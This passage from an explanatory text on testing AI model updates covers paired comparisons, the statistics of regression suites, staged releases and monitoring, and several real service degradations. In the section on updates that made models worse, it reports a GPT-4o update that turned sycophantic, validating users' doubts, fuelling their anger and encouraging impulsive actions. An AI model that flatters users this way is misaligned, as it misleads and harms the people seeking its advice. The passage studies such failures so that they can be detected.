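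The supplier can replace some of this judgement with measurement by comparing both versions on the same demands, as it would after a repair. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives a lower limit for the improvement, using only the tests whose results change. If 50 of 1,000 results change, 40 for the better and 10 for the worse, the estimated gain is 3 percentage points. Allowing for chance, at least 64% of changes are improvements and at least 3.6% of results change, so the gain is at least (2 × 0.64 − 1) × 3.6%, or about 1 percentage point, with 97.5% confidence.

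Small comparisons often can't show whether an update has improved a model. *SGM* (2025) reports average gains of more than 2 points in an image classifier's accuracy over 25 and 30 paired runs. The lower limits on those gains were −80 and −66 points, so they did not rule out a large loss. The method that produced these limits is very cautious, but a developer who needs a guarantee would have to do many more paired runs.

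### Updates that made models worse

Developers of language models have repeatedly released changes that made their services worse in ways their tests missed. Zhao reports that, as early as 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

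The update's scores on OpenAI's test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

The trial's weakness was in the oracle, since people often like being agreed with and may rate a sycophantic answer well. The operational profile was probably not the main problem, because the trial used real users' demands. A larger trial would have measured the same misleading approval more precisely. The update also added user ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks helped to weaken the signal that had limited sycophancy.

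Two further details weaken "no worse" arguments. OpenAI had tested the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but it suspects that they caused the problem in combination. Evidence that each change is harmless alone therefore does not show that they are harmless together. Use had also changed. OpenAI says that people were seeking deeply personal advice from ChatGPT much more often than they had a year earlier, which made sycophancy more harmful.

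A service can also get worse without anyone retraining the model. In August and September 2025, three bugs in the infrastructure that runs Anthropic's Claude models degraded some of their answers. *Model output quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's notice that one bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to that model were affected, according to *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (InfoQ, 2025).

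Willison's *A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which protects users but makes rare failures harder to investigate.

Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming agent. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, notes that the models were not to blame. The problems came from three changes to the software around them:

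- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting too long. Its tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks, The Decoder reports. Users complained, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
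- On 16 April, it added an instruction to be less wordy. Together with other instructions, this made the agent's code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

Because the changes affected different users at different times, Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ (2026) reports that employees were using different builds from the public, that the deletion bug appeared only in old sessions, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from changed instructions. A supplier that recorded only the model's name would have seen no version change in any of these cases. The version record therefore has to cover everything that affects the answer, which for Zhao includes the instructions, filters, document retrieval, caching and routing.

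### What would have caught these failures

Developers have three main ways to catch a bad update. A *regression suite* is a set of tests run on every new version. In a *staged release*, developers give the new version to a small share of users before everyone else. *Monitoring* means continuously checking a sample of the live service. The table shows what each would probably have caught.

| Problem | Regression suite | Staged release | Monitoring |
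|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Yes, with tests for sycophancy | Not if judged by users' approval | Yes, but after release |
| Infrastructure bugs | Only if run repeatedly on the live service | Only if it also covered infrastructure changes | Yes, if results were separated by model and hardware |
| Less reasoning | Yes, Anthropic measured a small loss | Probably, from complaints | Yes |
| Deleted reasoning | Only with sessions left idle for an hour | Yes, if it lasted long enough and examined old sessions | Yes, if old sessions were examined separately |
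| Less wordy answers | Yes, with enough tests | Only with a large trial | Slowly |

The reduction in reasoning was a different kind of mistake from the rest. Anthropic knew about the loss of quality but misjudged how much it would matter to users compared with speed. More tests would have measured the loss more precisely, but they would not have shown how users weighed it against speed.

Detecting a small drop in success rate after an update takes many tests. If the true rate falls from 90% to 87%, a supplier needs about 1,400 separate tests of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no fall. Running both versions on the same demands reduces the number needed. If only the old version succeeds on 7% of all demands, and only the new version succeeds on 4%, about 750 demands are enough.

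For rare and severe failures, a regression suite is safer than a staged release. Suppose an update raises the gas supplier's failure rate on emergencies from 10% to 30%. If the supplier gives the update to a tenth of its customers for a week, it will receive about 23 emergencies and should expect seven failures instead of two. It would probably notice, but only after the update had mishandled about five more reports of gas leaks than the old version would have. If it ran its 626 emergency tests before release, it would see about 188 failures instead of 63 and put no customer in danger.

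A staged release is more useful for problems that nobody thought to test, as long as it lasts long enough for slow problems to appear and someone judges the answers carefully instead of relying on ratings. InfoQ reports that Anthropic now plans gradual releases with a waiting period, will run broader tests for each change to its instructions, and will have more employees use the public build. OpenAI plans to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and says it will block a release over poor behaviour even when user trials look good.

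Monitoring catches changes that the supplier did not make or did not know about. Suppose experts judge 100 random conversations a day. The usual failure rate of 2.35% gives about 16 failures a week. If the supplier investigates whenever it finds 26 or more in a week, it will raise a false alarm in fewer than one week in 50, and it will have about a 90% chance of noticing within a week if the failure rate doubles. But the week's sample will include only about seven emergencies, far too few to reveal most changes in that class.

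The supplier can monitor emergencies separately by sending the live service 50 test emergencies a day, drawn at random from a large collection. If it investigates whenever ten or more fail in a day, an assistant that fails on 10% of emergencies will cause a false alarm about once every 40 days, while a rise to 30% will trigger an alarm on 96% of days. The daily tests also cover changes that the model's provider makes without telling the supplier. As with repairs, the supplier should keep some of these tests away from its developers.

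Zhao suggests combining light monitoring with occasional full assessments, and giving each reliability claim a review date and a list of changes that require an earlier review. If the share of emergencies changed, the gas supplier would need new weights and perhaps more tests. If the judge changed, the supplier would need to review stored conversations again. It would need to run the full emergency suite on a new model or instruction before any customer used it.
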